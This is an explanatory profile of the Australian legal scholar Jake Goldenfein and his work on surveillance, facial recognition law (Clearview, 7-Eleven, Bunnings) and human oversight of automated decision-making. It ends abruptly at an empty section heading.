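# Jake Goldenfein: legal scholar of surveillance, data and automated decision-making

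## Education, academic posts and research roles

Jake Goldenfein is a law and technology scholar and an Associate Professor at Melbourne Law School, part of the University of Melbourne in Australia. He writes about how the law treats people when companies and governments watch them, collect data about them and sort them with software. He is also a Chief Investigator at the Automated Decision-Making and Society research centre (ADM+S). Cambridge University Press published his first book, *Monitoring Laws*, in 2019. These details come from his Melbourne Law School staff page, *Associate Professor Jake Goldenfein*.

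### From Melbourne to New York and back

Goldenfein took most of his degrees at the university where he now teaches. The staff directory entry, the University of Melbourne's *A/Prof Jake Goldenfein*, lists two bachelor's degrees from Melbourne, one of them with honours, and a PhD. It also lists a graduate diploma from the "Victorian College of Law", under that name and without a subject. (Diplomas of this sort in Australia usually cover the practical training that law graduates need before a court admits them to practice.)

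The directory doesn't give a year for Goldenfein's doctorate. His byline still listed him as a PhD candidate at Melbourne Law School in 2013, when the *UNSW Law Journal* published his article *Police Photography and Privacy*, about police who film people in public. By April 2019 he was signing his papers as Dr.

Goldenfein became a lecturer at Swinburne Law School in Melbourne in 2016, according to his record in KrimDok, a German criminology catalogue, which cites his Swinburne profile. While at Swinburne, he also sat on the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group, according to his contributor note at the technology news site InnovationAus.

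He kept the lectureship when he took up a postdoctoral fellowship at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology campus in New York. The author note to Goldenfein (2019), *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, lists both jobs. The German cataloguers consulted his Swinburne profile in January 2020 and still recorded him as a lecturer there, which suggests the overlap lasted for most of the fellowship.

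His host at Cornell Tech was the Digital Life Initiative, a research group that studies how digital technology bears on ethics, politics and quality of life. Its founding director is Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science who works on privacy, bias and accountability in computer systems. When the Initiative advertised for new fellows in 2022, the topics it listed included surveillance, the governance of online platforms, content moderation, algorithmic discrimination and "digital political economy" (Taft, *2022 Fellowships at the Digital Life Initiative, Cornell Tech*). Goldenfein had left two years earlier, but his own publications cover much the same topics.

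The Digital Life Initiative's newsletter, *DLI Dispatch* (2020), dates his fellowship to 2018–20 and names some of his collaborators. He studied Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic literature, with two other fellows, Sebastian Benthall and Eran Toch, and with Daniel Griffin of the University of California, Berkeley. They were interested in how far universities had come to depend on a private company to find research and to measure and profile researchers. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, he wrote an article for the magazine *Jacobin* with Salomé Viljoen, another fellow, and Ben Green of the AI Now Institute. Technology firms were then offering to help governments track the disease, and the public heard that it would have to give up some privacy for the sake of health. The three argued that a society could have the public health benefits of data without accepting abusive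 surveillance.

Goldenfein joined the faculty of Melbourne Law School in 2020. An author note from his time in New York, Phenomenal World's *Jake Goldenfein*, announced the move for later that year. He was a Senior Lecturer on arrival or soon after. An older biography, Periscope's *Dr Jake Goldenfein*, lists him in that post, teaching a subject called Regulating Digital Platforms, and as an Associate of the Initiative at Cornell Tech. The law school now lists him as an Associate Professor but gives no date for the promotion. Several websites still show outdated titles. His author page at the journal Internet Policy Review, for instance, lists him as a Senior Lecturer and as an Associate Investigator at ADM+S.

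### ADM+S and his part in it

ADM+S is an Australian Research Council (ARC) Centre of Excellence, one of the large, long-running programmes that several universities carry out together. The ARC is the government agency that funds much of Australia's university research. Dan Tehan, then education minister, announced the centre's founding grant of A$31.8 million in *Improving automated decision making*, a joint release with the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology. The centre started work on 28 August 2020, the year Goldenfein moved to Melbourne Law School. By its formal launch, its funding had grown to as much as A$71 million over seven years, including contributions from the universities and partner organisations, according to *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence* (Dela Cruz, 2021), a report on the centre's own website.

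RMIT University in Melbourne hosts the centre, and Julian Thomas directs it. Seven other universities, including Melbourne and Swinburne, each have a node of the centre, and Goldenfein belongs to the Melbourne node. According to ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025*, the centre had 230 members and about A$7.3 million in cash income that year. The ARC supplied A$5.5 million of this, the universities A$1.2 million and the partner organisations A$640,000. The universities and partners also contributed about A$5.2 million in kind, mostly the working time of academics whose salaries they were already paying.

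Some of the ADM+S centre's partners are in the business it studies. The partners include Google Australia and the telephone company Telstra, as well as the Australian Red Cross, the public broadcaster ABC, the German watchdog group AlgorithmWatch and Cornell Tech. ADM+S describes its research as independent, and the accounts give some support for this because all 20 partners together contributed less than a tenth of the cash. That doesn't prove independence, since a company can also have influence through access to data or people, and the accounts don't give a monetary value for that access.

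The centre divides its research into four programs: Data, Machines, Institutions and People. The Institutions program covers law, regulation, courts, markets, contracts and technical standards. The Machines program covers the design of the systems and how it could incorporate values such as fairness and explanation. Goldenfein's brief as a Chief Investigator was to get these two programs working together, according to Dela Cruz (2023), *Prof Daniel Angus and Dr Jake Goldenfein appointed Chief Investigators at ADM+S*. Until that announcement, on 27 January 2023, he was an Associate Investigator, working on the technology that e-commerce firms use to monitor workers and increase their output, and on the platforms that manage delivery drone traffic.

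Chief Investigators on an ARC grant are the academics responsible for the research it funds. In its guidelines for Centres of Excellence, the Australian Research Council (2024) treats their responsibilities separately from those of Partner Investigators, who come from the partner organisations. ADM+S includes both Chief and Associate Investigators in its leadership team, so Goldenfein's 2023 promotion from Associate to Chief Investigator was within that team. An executive committee handles the centre's strategy, staffing and budgets, and he was not among its 16 members in 2025. He chaired the editorial committee, which looks after the centre's working papers and its site on the publishing platform Medium, and sat on the committee that oversees training for doctoral students and junior researchers.

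The university's list of Goldenfein's works also includes a 2023 submission by the ADM+S centre to the Australian government's consultation on safe and responsible AI. Because the submission reflects what a group of researchers could agree on, it may contain more or less than Goldenfein himself believes.

### The concepts his work relies on

Tehan's announcement defined *automated decision-making* too narrowly, as "the process where machines make decisions without human involvement". Suppose a welfare office has software that scores each claim, and an official who signs off whatever the score suggests. Under the minister's definition, these decisions would not count as automated because an official signs them, although the software has done most of the deciding. A better definition covers any use of software to make or substantially shape decisions about people, whether the software follows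 rules written by a programmer or uses machine learning to derive its own rules from a large number of examples. ADM+S uses a still broader definition, which also includes the data, the institutions that set the rules, and the people who design, use or are subject to the system.

*Profiling* is the automated evaluation of a person's traits, behaviour or likely conduct. The most important definition in Goldenfein's writing comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. He points out in his 2019 paper that under this definition the classification is legally significant even if no discrimination follows. A bank whose software sorts its customers into reliable and unreliable payers has profiled them, even if it never turns anyone down. Profiling and automated decision-making often occur together, but either can happen alone. A speed camera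 can trigger a fine through an automated decision without evaluating the driver's character, and an advertiser may hold a detailed profile of somebody and never act on it.

*Personal data* is information about a person whom someone has identified or could reasonably identify. The Australian legal term is "personal information". It need not include a name; a number plate or a photograph of a face counts if somebody can connect it to an individual with reasonable effort. Nor does it need to be secret or embarrassing, which is where the two bodies of law that Goldenfein works with begin to differ.

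Privacy law differs from data protection law, though the two are easily confused, especially in Australia, where the main data protection statute is called the Privacy Act. Privacy law in the older sense protects a sphere of life from intrusion and exposure. Goldenfein traces it partly to 1890, when the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right "to be let alone" by newspapers with cameras, and partly to the old rule that officers of the state may not enter a home as they please. The best-known modern form of this kind of privacy law is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private and family life. A court applying such a right asks whether someone has interfered with a person's private life and, if so, whether there was a good enough reason.

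Data protection law governs what information an organisation may collect about identifiable people, what it may use that information for, how long it may keep it and whether the people concerned can see and correct it. These rules can apply to facts that were never private.

Goldenfein opened his 2013 article with a case that shows the practical difference. In October 2010 Lisa Caripis went to a climate rally at the Hazelwood power station in the Australian state of Victoria. The police arrested nobody, but they recorded 70 minutes of video, 124 minutes of aerial footage and seven still photographs. Caripis appeared in some of this material. She complained to the state's privacy commissioner that the police were keeping the images. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and a tribunal reviewed that decision in July 2012. According to Goldenfein, it was the first Australian case in which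 anyone invoked the right to privacy against police photography in a public place.

Caripis had a weak privacy claim in the traditional sense, having been in plain view at a public protest with nothing intimate revealed. Goldenfein argued that such claims focus on the wrong harm. In his view, people in these cases are harmed less by being photographed than by the photograph's entry into an archive or database, where the state can link it to an identity and treat the person as a suspect. He therefore proposed data protection law as a possible alternative.

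An obvious objection to looking beyond privacy law is that European judges had already brought police files under Article 8. Goldenfein's own footnotes report that in *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights indicated that merely storing information about a person can engage the right to private life, whatever anyone does with it later. His reply concerns the courts' reasoning more than their results. He thought they were stretching a doctrine that had grown up around homes and newspapers, perhaps at the cost of its coherence, and he singled out the test of whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy" as a poor fit. A protester on a public road can hardly expect that nobody will see her, but she might still object to the police keeping a file on her.

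The same article gives a much older example of the alternative. British regulations under an Act of 1891 barred prison officials from photographing prisoners awaiting trial. If officials did so anyway and the prisoner was then acquitted, they had to destroy the photographs and any measurements and fingerprints. Goldenfein calls these provisions "proto-privacy protections", but they look at least as much like early data protection, because they limited what officials could collect and keep, regardless of whether the prisoner's face was private.

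Goldenfein's work has since developed along three lines. He studies digital surveillance, including profiling and facial recognition, extending the subject of the 2013 article and *Monitoring Laws* to machine learning. He also studies two safeguards meant to keep automated decisions in check: the "human in the loop", who reviews or overrides the software's output, and AI explanations, which give reasons for that output. He leads an ADM+S project in this area. Finally, he studies how law shapes the data economy, and has research grants on generative AI in academic publishing and on the market for AI training datasets.

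## Profiling, computer vision and facial recognition

Goldenfein's first book, *Monitoring Laws* (2019), is a history of how governments have profiled people since the invention of photography and how the law has responded. He argues that law has restrained profiling only where it has been able to protect people's identity. He thinks this approach is now failing because lawyers and data scientists mean different things by "identity". Privacy and data protection law are based on the idea that individuals define who they are, while profiling systems, as Goldenfein wrote in his *Book Announcement*, interpret the same people as patterns of behaviour.

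### From police photographs to risk scores

The history starts with police photographs, which Goldenfein had already covered in his 2013 article. Britain set up a photographic register of habitual criminals around 1870, and by 1873 it held more than 43,000 images. Only a handful had helped to identify a reoffender, because officials had no practical way to search the collection. Alphonse Bertillon, a French police official, addressed this problem by indexing photographs by prisoners' body measurements. In *The Image and Institutional Identity*, the book's second chapter, Goldenfein describes such systems as the first efforts to reduce identity to numbers.

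European judges took well over a century to object to police keeping records of unconvicted people. In 1973 the European Commission of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a woman whom British police had forcibly photographed after arresting her at a protest against apartheid. The police had told her that they would keep the pictures in case she caused trouble again. The Commission saw no privacy problem, since the police had not entered her home or shown the pictures to the public. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights took a different approach, ruling in *S and Marper* that British police could not keep the DNA and fingerprints of unconvicted people indefinitely. It was particularly concerned about the stigma of treating innocent people like convicts.

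English judges extended this reasoning to police photographs in 2012. A year later the Court of Appeal ruled for Catt, an elderly protester whose details the police held in a database of domestic extremists, even though he had no reasonable expectation of privacy at a public demonstration. The UK Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2015, but the European Court of Human Rights found for Catt in 2019. Goldenfein concludes in *Images and Biometrics* that privacy law becomes useful against government profiling only when judges drop the "reasonable expectation" test and look at what the state does with the data.

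Australian law was less help to Lisa Caripis, the climate protester in his 2013 article. The tribunal decided against her on privacy and also on data protection, the body of law that Goldenfein was recommending. The police had to destroy personal information once they no longer needed it for any purpose, but the tribunal accepted that they needed the footage to plan for future protests. It also read a public records standard as requiring them to keep the footage for seven years. Data protection law applied to the archive, as Goldenfein said it should, but it did not require the police to destroy the footage. He acknowledged this problem and suggested that the tribunal should have tested the records standard against the right to privacy.

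Secret dossiers raised a different fear, that the files might be wrong. Nineteenth-century political police gathered facts, many of them trivial, about people who had never been in trouble with the law, and tried to predict what they would do. People could not correct files they didn't know existed. In *Dossiers, Behavioural Data, and Secret Speculation*, Goldenfein traces later legal protections partly to this fear.

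Those protections arrived after governments had acquired computers, when legislators gave people the right to see the information organisations held about them and to correct mistakes. In *Data Subject Rights and the Importance of Access*, Goldenfein links these rights to informational self-determination, the German constitutional idea that a person's own self-image should be the main source of their identity. He also argues that the rights work less well as profiling becomes more sophisticated. Someone can correct a file that lists a conviction they never had, but they can't do much about a score that software has calculated from accurate facts about them and many other people.

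Police forces now use such scores to predict crime, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Automation, Actuarial Identity, and Law Enforcement Informatics*, Goldenfein traces the methods to nineteenth-century statistics, supermarket management and the operations research of the Vietnam War. The concern this time is that the calculation is opaque and may be unfair, and the legal response is called algorithmic accountability. Part of this response borrows transparency and due process from the law on government decisions. The rest consists of technical methods for making a model's calculations fairer or easier to explain.

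Goldenfein thinks technical constraints are necessary, but in *Algorithmic Accountability and the Statistical Legal Subject* he warns that lawyers may end up letting data scientists and their employers decide what counts as fair. For example, an engineer might call a bail score fair if it is wrong equally often for black and white defendants, while a defendant might still think it unfair to stay in jail because of what other people did. Adjusting the error rates wouldn't resolve that complaint, and a court that measured fairness by error rates would never consider it.

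Goldenfein's own proposals, in *Person, Place, and Contest in the World State*, would give people some power over how software interprets them. "World state" is a computer vision term for the condition of the world that a system infers from its measurements, but Goldenfein uses it for the whole process of translating people and places into computational form. Under "contestation by design", systems would include a way for people to challenge how they have been interpreted. He also suggests a "composite" legal person, a legal identity that would act as an interface between human beings and the systems that profile them, and so constrain the profiling. The final chapter, *Law and Legal Automation in the World State*, treats technical environments with legal rules built into them as emerging jurisdictions.

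His own warning about fairness tools also applies to these proposals. The same data scientists he doesn't want deciding what is fair will probably write the software through which people contest a classification.

Reviews of *Monitoring Laws* in academic journals are hard to find, so it is unclear what other scholars made of the book. The publisher's page carries warm endorsements from three academics in Australia, Mark Andrejevic, Fleur Johns and Dan Hunter. These aren't much evidence of how scholars received it, because publishers use endorsements to sell books and Andrejevic has since written with Goldenfein.

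### Computational empiricism

The later chapters cover machines that classify people from pictures. *From Photographic Image to Computer Vision* opens in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, a doctoral student, won the annual image-labelling competition ImageNet by 10.8 per cent. Krizhevsky used a neural network, a program that learns from examples which features of an image matter. With older programs, engineers had to choose features such as a nose or a moustache themselves.

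In his 2019 paper on computer vision, Goldenfein used the name *computational empiricism* for an outlook he saw spreading with these programs. People who hold it believe that outside measurement is a better guide to a person than anything the person says, and that computation will uncover a hidden truth about the person if the measurements are fine enough. They let software choose which parts of the measurement matter. Goldenfein grants that none of this is unique to computer vision. Doctors with stethoscopes, for example, were already learning to listen to the body instead of the patient. But he thinks the combination becomes something new when people use it to decide who someone is.

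His main historical example is Francis Galton, the founder of British eugenics. In 1877 Galton superimposed portraits of convicts on a single photographic plate, hoping that the average would show what a criminal looks like. Instead, the features he had thought typical of criminals faded as he added faces, leaving, in his words, the "common humanity in all".

Modern researchers have repeated the experiment with neural networks. In 2016, Wu and Zhang used 1,856 identity photographs, about half of them of people with a criminal conviction, and reported that computation could separate the two groups although neither the eye nor simple facial measurements could. Wang and Kosinski (2018) studied sexual orientation using 14,438 facial images, 6,076 of them of people whom Facebook data identified as gay, and a network that turned each face into 4,096 scores. They concluded that faces contain more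 information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. For Goldenfein, the important change is that these researchers ask people to accept a result because they can't see it, whereas Galton needed people to see the result for themselves.

Goldenfein thinks the usual criticism of such classifiers, that they are biased, is worth making but can backfire. When researchers expose bias, companies fix it and sell the improved product more widely, as Microsoft did in 2018 when it reduced its facial recognition errors across skin tones and genders. They can do this without anyone asking whether a computer should be the authority on what kind of person someone is. He writes that if the law demands only better systems, the result could be "a fair, transparent, and non-prejudicial totalitarianism".

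He says much the same about inaccuracy, but his argument here is weaker. He sets aside whether the classifiers work, because he doubts that the answer will decide whether governments adopt them. He relies on the criminologist Nicole Rafter, who argued that phrenology, the reading of character from the skull, profoundly changed criminology despite being false, because it taught people to look for measurable causes of crime.

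Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov argue on scientific grounds that deep learning can't extract information that isn't in the picture, and that people should distrust claims to find hidden meaning where human judges see none. Goldenfein finds this "peculiar", since machine learning is meant to find meaning in measurements too fine for humans to interpret. His objection doesn't answer their argument, because a network may well find patterns in a medical scan that a doctor misses, but that wouldn't show that faces contain evidence of criminality. A network trained on faces might be separating two sets of photographs by grooming, expression or lighting. Showing this is also useful in law, because courts can reject unreliable evidence and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

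Goldenfein's argument is much stronger for classifiers that work. If software could reliably identify gay people from photographs, it would put them in more danger, but critics could no longer object that the science was bad.

For such cases he favours what the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt calls "agonistic" machine learning. It would require organisations that base decisions on machine learning to explore other ways of representing the same person as data. If two reasonable models of a borrower disagreed, a bank could hardly present either as the truth about the borrower. It's less clear what this would achieve if the models agreed. Goldenfein says the idea needs more legal and technical work.

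### Images as operations

In his chapter *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* (2024), Goldenfein applied this interest in machine vision to the pictures of faces that people put online. He starts from the idea that lawyers treat a picture as a representation of somebody, which other people may look at and draw conclusions from. Under the GDPR, a recognisable face is usually personal data, but the photograph becomes biometric data only after technical processing that allows someone to identify a particular person. Biometric data of that kind has stronger protection, and an organisation usually needs explicit consent to process it.

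His next premise is that machines now use most online images as steps in a process. He takes this idea of the *operational image* from the film-maker Harun Farocki and the artist Trevor Paglen. Andrejevic and Zala Volcic give the example of a shop where a camera recognises someone on a watch list, and the system calls security and locks the doors without anyone having to look at a picture. Goldenfein argues that if software can extract measurements from any clear photograph of a face, every such photograph is already a biometric sample.

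He then points out that facial recognition has a supply chain. One group collects pictures, another often trains or tests a model on them, and a company sells the finished product. He says that privacy law works reasonably well on the product, because someone is using it to identify people, but that concepts such as consent and identifiability are hard to apply earlier in the chain, where the pictures are raw material.

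The *Bridges* case is an example of courts applying the law to a product. South Wales Police filmed crowds at public events and compared the faces with a watch list in real time. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that this violated the right to private life, because the rules left the police too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. Goldenfein describes this ruling, although his footnote cites the 2019 High Court judgment, which the police won. The judges placed facial recognition somewhere between photographing people and taking their fingerprints, and they could decide the case without settling what kind of thing a face image is.

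The regulator in the 7-Eleven case did have to settle that question. The convenience store chain had put tablets in its Australian shops to collect customer feedback, and the tablets photographed the people who used them. Software estimated each customer's age and gender and made a *faceprint*, a numerical template of the face. It compared the faceprints from each 24-hour period and flagged repeated matches, so the company could spot people who answered the survey more than once. Staff saw only blurred images.

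7-Eleven argued that it held no personal information because it wasn't trying to find out who anyone was. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, disagreed because the software had to distinguish each customer from the others and assign them a unique identifier to know whether a face had appeared before. The OAIC also decided that the raw photographs were biometric information, since the company had collected them for biometric identification. This decision about the photographs was similar to Goldenfein's own view of images, but he dismissed it as an outlier that came more from confusion than from a considered position, and noted that the OAIC had not repeated it.

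### Clearview and the companies that escape

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. It scrapes about 1.5 billion images a month from the internet and stores each with the web address of the page it came from. Its software extracts biometric measurements from every face and converts them into a hash, a string of numbers representing the face. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the software hashes it, compares it with the database and returns the matching pictures and their web addresses.

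The French and Australian regulators both ruled against Clearview in late 2021. Both reasoned, in part, that someone who posts a holiday picture would not expect it to end up in a search engine for the police. Goldenfein calls this reliance on expectations "a flimsy hook", because people's expectations will change once they know that companies scrape everything. A regulator could reply that a common practice can still be unreasonable, but Goldenfein's criticism is consistent with what he had written about police photographs a decade earlier. He had also discussed the Australian case in 2022 in *Clearview AI facial recognition case highlights need for clarity on law*, an article written with Megan Richardson and Andrejevic for the consumer group CHOICE.

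Goldenfein argues that privacy law can't cope with the supply chain, even though Clearview lost. He says regulators caught Clearview because it did every step itself. It scraped the pictures, analysed the faces and sold the identifications, so regulators could connect the scraping to a product that identified people. Most of the industry divides up the work. For example, a research group may publish a dataset of faces without names and leave the biometric analysis to whoever downloads it.

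Such groups argue that pictures without names aren't personal information, that they publish only web addresses and no pictures, or that they have a legitimate interest in the work. Some don't scrape anything. The makers of the Brainwash dataset recorded customers through a webcam in a café, and researchers at Duke University filmed students walking between classes. Such pictures are valuable because the people in them aren't posing, just as people rarely pose for surveillance cameras. Goldenfein expects the EU's AI Act to change little. It bans untargeted scraping to build "facial recognition databases", but he thinks that phrase doesn't cover a collection of nameless faces.

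Goldenfein makes a good case that regulators have left the dataset makers alone, but he hasn't quite shown that privacy law is the reason. A German data protection authority already holds that a photograph contains personal data whenever someone could identify the people in it, even if they aren't named. The British regulator is less strict. On the German view, dataset makers need a lawful basis, and a determined regulator could make them prove they have one. Goldenfein cites no ruling in which a dataset maker won on the defences he lists. Perhaps regulators have been slow, or short of money.

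Lawmakers could try to close the gap by treating every photograph of a face as biometric data from the start. But a school with a class photograph, or a charity with pictures of its summer fair, might then need explicit consent from every recognisable person. The drafters of the GDPR foresaw this problem. According to Recital 51, part of the law's explanatory preamble, photographs should not automatically count as a specially protected category. Goldenfein doesn't propose treating all photographs of faces as biometric data. Such a rule would fit badly with his argument, because it would mostly produce more requests for consent, and he thinks consent makes sense only if humans are the ones browsing the internet.

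Illinois's biometric privacy law instead excludes photographs but applies as soon as a company extracts biometric information from one, whether or not the company knows whose face it is. TikTok argued that the facial measurements it took for filters and advertising were anonymous, but settled for $92 million. The Illinois law doesn't stop anyone from collecting the photographs, however. A third option is to look at what the collector intends to do with a photograph, as the OAIC did with 7-Eleven.

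### Facial recognition in Australian shops in 2026

Australia has since moved towards that third option, in a case about the hardware chain Bunnings. From 2018, Bunnings used cameras to compare customers' faces with a database of a few hundred people it suspected of violence, theft or fraud. The software held the numerical version of each customer's face only briefly in temporary memory, according to iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed*. The OAIC's Privacy Commissioner ruled against the company in November 2024.

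Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal and argued, among other things, that a picture of a face isn't biometric data. The Tribunal rejected this on 4 February 2026, holding that a face image can be biometric in some contexts, though not in all (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026). The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Facial recognition and the Privacy Act*, summarises the rule as covering both the images a business uses for automated matching and the templates it makes from them. So the 7-Eleven finding no longer looks like an outlier. Goldenfein's judgment was reasonable when his chapter came out in March 2024, but it is now out of date.

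The Tribunal still decided that Bunnings could scan faces without consent, under an exception in the Privacy Act, because of serious crime and violence in its stores, though it upheld the findings that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly and lacked adequate privacy policies and procedures. The Commissioner did not appeal, but the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". In *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, Margarita Vladimirova of Monash University warned that the technology could spread through shops and other private premises under the exception.

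This result complicates Goldenfein's argument, which attributed much of the law's trouble to a mistaken idea of what an image is. The Tribunal accepted that these images were biometric from the moment of capture but still allowed the scanning, so for shoppers the exceptions to consent now matter more than the definition of biometric information. The definition also still gives little protection against a dataset maker who never matches a face, because it depends on what the business does with the image.

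The OAIC updated its guidance after the ruling (Dino, 2026, *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces*). A shop can scan faces without consent if, for example, it reasonably believes that scanning is necessary to prevent a serious threat to someone's safety, and asking for consent would be impracticable. It must assess the privacy risks and tell everyone whose face it may capture. According to White & Case's *Australia Privacy Update*, a general sign about surveillance isn't enough, and the OAIC expects shops to immediately delete the data of people who don't match. In the OAIC's surveys, the share of Australians who count facial recognition among the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026, according to its *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

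Retailers are moving ahead with facial recognition while the law is unsettled. The Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) reports that the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths were running trials by September 2026. Bunnings plans to bring its system back from early 2027, starting in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. At about the same time, the Tribunal will hear the discount chain Kmart's challenge to a separate ruling against its use of the technology.

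## Human oversight and explanation of automated decisions

Laws on automated decision-making rely heavily on two safeguards, a human in the loop and an explanation of the AI's decision. Lawmakers expect the human to catch mistakes and answer for the result, and the explanation to show people whether they have grounds to object.

In government, human oversight and explanation often go together, because officials usually have to give reasons. According to *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, a computer can reasonably decide on a sport fishing licence by itself as long as the applicant can soon appeal to a person. But most official decisions need a rationale from the start, which pushes governments to add a human and lose some of the savings they expected from automation.

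Much of Goldenfein's recent work is about whether these safeguards do what lawmakers expect of them.

### The European rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or legislation allows it. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

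Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and then argue that the article doesn't apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. In February 2025 it ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a particular result, and that providing only a formula isn't enough.

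Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs the system. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Providers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to override the output or stop the system, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 86 gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role.

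The AI Act became law in August 2024, and Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

### The doubts behind the ADM+S project

Goldenfein leads ADM+S's *Humans, Machines, and Decision Responsibility*, a project with 15 researchers at seven Australian universities. A group wrote the project's description, but the doubts in it recur in his own writing.

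A human reviewer may merely rubber-stamp automated decisions. Wagner (2019) calls this "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?* and discusses possible cases in self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and social media moderation.

The researchers also doubt that explanations help much. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan might learn that her short credit history counted against her, but she cannot change that. The bank's employee might learn which facts most affected the software's decision, but not whether they should have. According to ADM+S, explanations may even distract people from asking why an organisation makes its decisions this way.

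The most serious worry is that people can easily blame the reviewer who approves a bad recommendation and forget the managers who bought the software, chose its purpose and set the pace of work. In the words of the project description, this risks "cleaving accountability away from the true sites of decision responsibility".

The project studies how systems should explain themselves to the people who work with them, and how organisations divide authority and responsibility and determine what counts as a decision. It covers news and media, social services, transport and health. The project's page lists it as active and reports no findings, so for now the evidence for the doubts comes from other research.

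### An invented example: 200 cases a day

Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, suggest asking what options and information a person reviewing software recommendations has, and how much time and liability they have. Suppose a welfare officer reviews 200 recommendations in a 7.5-hour day. Even without breaks, the officer has only 135 seconds for each case.

Halving the caseload would help by giving the officer four and a half minutes for each case, but the agency would need twice as many officers. Dividing the time unevenly would be cheaper. If the officer gave 30 seconds to each of 160 simple cases, the other 40 could have more than nine minutes each.

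This works only if the officer can tell which cases are simple. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people often mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so follow the software's advice less just when it would help them most. He concludes that people who know they have this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI. That is good advice if the software is better than the officer at hard cases, but bad advice if the agency has given the software a wrong rule, because nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

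A better explanation might let the officer use the 135 seconds well. If the software showed that it recommended refusal because of a particular income record, the officer could check the record and might find that it belonged to somebody else. But the officer would have to read the explanation in the same 135 seconds, and the explanation wouldn't settle whether the agency should refuse people on that ground.

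Authority matters at least as much. If the officer had to write a ten-minute justification for every disagreement with the software and nothing for agreement, each disagreement would use up the time for more than four other cases, and a tired officer would have good reason to agree. Real authority to refuse would require removing that penalty, and probably stopping managers from treating disagreements as poor performance.

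Even an officer with plenty of time and authority reviews files one by one. If the software wrongly turned down everyone with seasonal work, the officer might correct a few of those cases without seeing the pattern. To fix the problem, someone would have to look at all the cases together and have the power to change the software.

### What the human is for

Lawmakers often add a human to automated decision-making without deciding what the human should do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm is bad at something humans are good at, and add a human. But humans and machines affect each other, so the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone.

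They want lawmakers to choose the human's role openly and regulate the whole system around it. The human might be there to protect the dignity of the person affected, to take responsibility, to slow the process down, or, in the "warm body" role, to preserve somebody's job. Spending 135 seconds on a case may be enough for an officer whose role is to slow things down, but probably not for one who is supposed to find errors.

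Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, start instead from how much the human can do. They borrow the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation, an imaginary computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their model the outside source is a human. They count a question as a "real query" only if the answer can change which outputs are possible, and they use this to separate three kinds of oversight:

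- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real queries. The human can stop the process but can't otherwise influence it.
- In *endpoint action*, the machine asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the human's answer becomes the result.
- In *involved interaction*, the machine asks more than one and does further work between the answers.

Their example is a route planner, which could show a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or plan the trip with the driver from the departure time onwards. The invented welfare officer would be doing trivial monitoring if she could only block a recommendation, and endpoint action if she could replace it with her own decision. In involved interaction, she might tell the software to ignore a doubtful record, see what it then recommended, and continue working with it.

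This is more precise than "meaningful human oversight", and it shows that a reviewer who can only stop the process has little power, however skilled she is. But it measures only formal power. An officer who may replace any recommendation counts as an endpoint decision-maker even if she never has time to do it. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that people differ from abstract oracles. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions can be formally equivalent to picking one item from a list of more than a million, but it is only reasonable to ask a person to answer the questions. Their list of ways oversight fails includes too little time to react, fatigue and a lack of courage.

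They also find a trade-off between explanation and responsibility. When the human and the machine pass the work back and forth, the result is easier to explain, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, but it is harder to say who is responsible for it. Legal requirements for a clear explanation and a clearly responsible human may therefore conflict.

### Who the human is

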